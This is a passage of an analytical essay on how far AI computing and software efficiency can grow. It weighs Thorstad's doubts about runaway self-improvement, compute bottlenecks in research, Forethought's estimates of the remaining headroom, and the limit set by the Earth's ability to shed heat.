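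Prices give a rough idea of how much software contributes. The cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*. With computing per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year, hardware leaves about

13 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 8.7

as the yearly gain from everything else, including smaller models, better serving software and lower profit margins. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, likewise put the fall at six times the pace for computing. If hardware had stopped improving in 2023, most of the fall could have happened anyway.

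That figure tracks the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, so it may overstate progress. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers 3,208 models from 86 providers and finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by a factor of about 2.1 a year, though the rate changes considerably when tests that may have leaked into training data are left out. Reasoning models use more tokens, which outweighed the lower price of each token, so the price of a completed task stopped falling even as the quality of the work improved.

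Mathematics limits how much better algorithms can reduce the work of multiplying matrices. The standard method takes about n³ multiplications for two n by n matrices, and cleverer methods need fewer when n is large. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37 before OpenAI published a faster method in October 2026. In November the company released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, n³ is about 860 times n^2.25.

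AI companies are unlikely to see an 860-fold saving. The exponent describes how the work grows as grids get ever larger, and it ignores constant factors. In earlier methods with low exponents, those factors were so large that the methods would be faster than the ordinary one only on grids too big for any computer to store. Chips use the ordinary method because it suits their circuits and keeps rounding errors small. The proof also does little to limit other software gains, since most of them come from multiplying fewer or smaller grids, or from learning more from each multiplication.

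### Thorstad's doubts about runaway improvement

If software can improve on fixed hardware, AI that writes better AI software might keep improving itself. Dettmers dismisses this, arguing that a superintelligence would face the same diminishing returns as human engineers and could not speed up the manufacturing and testing of HBM. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a more careful case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may reach human level, but doubts that self-improvement would then accelerate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

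He argues against a strong claim. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. If intelligence instead doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years.

Physical limits are one of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt. His example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Denser chips needed more power than designers could safely put through them, factories came to cost billions of dollars, and transistors approached the size of atoms. He expects similar obstacles on every route to better AI. Engineers may find ways around them, but growth slows while they search.

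He also argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, and that one slow step can hold up a whole process. Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in Elo ratings, which measure playing strength.

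Thorstad responds to two earlier arguments for runaway growth. David Chalmers proposed that a more intelligent designer builds proportionally more intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer when the average person could not. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern continues. Bostrom argued that a first working simulation of a brain might allow quick improvements. Thorstad finds this plausible but sees no reason for the improvements to continue long enough to sustain runaway growth.

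A better reply is to accept that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad himself notes that some models of runaway growth include this. Suppose software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. Each round of improvement will then be faster than the last if doubling research effort makes software more than twice as good, and slower if it makes software less than twice as good.

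Thorstad's own evidence on Moore's law counts against his argument here. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, so keeping up the pace took 18 times the effort, or 4.2 doublings. Transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times over the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistor counts, well above the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because better chips do not turn directly into more chip research and AI software may behave differently, but falling research productivity does not by itself prevent acceleration.

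His evidence on intelligence depends on the choice of scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds, so if a player's rating rises steadily, their odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. He makes a stronger point when he asks what a thousandfold rise in intelligence would mean. An AI system could improve research enormously even if no one could quantify its intelligence.

### Whether research needs more chips

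Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer. By Amdahl's law, a process can become at most ten times faster if a tenth of it does not speed up. In AI research, the slow part may be experiments, because testing a new training method requires chips to train models. Forethought nevertheless treats progress through software alone as a real possibility.

Economists have a standard formula for work that needs two inputs. Let L be research effort by people or AI, and C the computing available for experiments, with both equal to 1 today:

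research output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of L × C. The next table keeps C at 1.

| ρ | Output with 1,000 times the research effort | Limit with unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 32 | none |

Whether a huge number of AI researchers would double the pace of research or increase it far more thus depends on small differences in ρ. Past data are of little help in estimating ρ, because AI companies have increased their staff and their computing together.

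People who expect computing to be the bottleneck point out that a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so a reliable test has to be nearly as large as the final training run. Others answer that careful researchers can learn a lot from small models, and that some improvements, such as faster kernels, take only minutes to test. Better algorithms also allow more experiments. If training a model of a given ability takes half the operations, the same chips can train twice as many such models. The extra experiments help only if results at earlier model sizes still apply to today's larger models, and I think most of the disagreement is about whether they do.

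Chinese companies provide some evidence that AI can progress with less computing. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Yet Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 on Epoch AI's index in July 2026, a level American models had passed by early March. That delay of a little over four months is small given the difference in computing. But companies that are behind can study published methods and the answers of leading models, so matching a result probably takes fewer experiments than achieving it first.

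### How much room is left

In March 2025, Forethought estimated how far effective compute could rise before reaching physical limits, leaving aside how fast it would rise. It put the possible gains at about 12 orders of magnitude from software, 6 from chip technology and 5 from making more chips on Earth. Forethought describes this work as a rough research note and says it has limited confidence in the methods.

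Forethought based its software figure on a comparison with human learning. A lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for some 30 years. Forethought assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6, then a future model, with 10²⁹ operations. If the two kinds of operation are equally useful, people learn with 100,000 times less computing, so software efficiency could still improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought then added 4 to 10 more, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution had to work within the limits of biology. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

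The first part is believable because people learn from far less language than models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words before adolescence, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. This gap also weakens Dettmers's claim that transformers leave little to improve. He may be right that they suit the hardware, but that is little evidence of how much a model could learn from each operation.

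Still, 10²⁹ was probably too high. Even Colossus 2, if it did nothing else, would need about three and a half years to perform that many operations, so the gap is likely nearer 4 orders of magnitude. The 10²⁴ figure also leaves out the computing needed to find the brain design that evolution gave the baby. The weakest step is adding the extra 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which make up more than half of the midpoint and rest on judgement about brains that nobody has built.

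Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve efficiency by about 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. The low end comes from the 200-fold estimate for conventional chips, and the high end assumes that chips reach the Landauer limit. But reliable logic needs roughly 100 times that minimum energy, and even a simple multiplier does far more switching than Forethought assumes with its ten erased bits per operation. At 100 switches per operation and 0.4 attojoules per switch, a chip would do 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule, about 3.4 orders of magnitude above the 10¹³ that Forethought used for 2025. Wires and memory would lower this further, and a gain of 6 orders of magnitude would require a kind of computer that does not exist.

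The production figure comes from multiplying two possible increases. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise 100-fold. It also supposes that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these would be an increase of about 300,000-fold, or a little over 5 orders of magnitude.

### The heat the Earth can shed

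The 3,000-fold increase is the weak step in that calculation. The world's electricity supply averages about 3.5 terawatts, so 3,000 times as much is roughly 10,500 terawatts. To deliver it, solar panels that convert 25% of an average 200 watts of sunlight per square metre would have to cover 210 million square kilometres, more than the Earth's land area of about 149 million. If the factor applies to all energy use instead of electricity, the panels would have to cover almost six times that area.

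Nearly all that electricity would end up as heat. Spread over the whole surface of the Earth, it comes to

10,500 × 10¹² W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 21 W/m²

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by around 3°C. The Earth would warm until it radiated the extra 21 watts per square metre into space, which by the same proportion means about 15°C of warming.

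This applies in full to power from nuclear reactors or from satellites that beam energy down. Solar panels on the ground add heat only by absorbing light that the surface used to reflect, because the rest of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. They add very little over dark ocean. A bright desert, where most people would want to build, reflects about 35% of sunlight and a panel perhaps 10%, so the panel absorbs an extra 25%, which is as much as it turns into electricity.

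Suppose people accept 1 extra watt of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, which would cause somewhat less than 1°C of warming. That allows about 510 terawatts. If AI gets 10 to 30% of this, as Forethought assumes, its chips could use about 15,000 times as much power as in early 2025, which limits growth in production to a little over 4 orders of magnitude. If AI computing kept growing 3.3-fold a year and chips became 40% more efficient each year, AI would use up its share in about 11 years, but at present prices the hardware would become unaffordable well before then.
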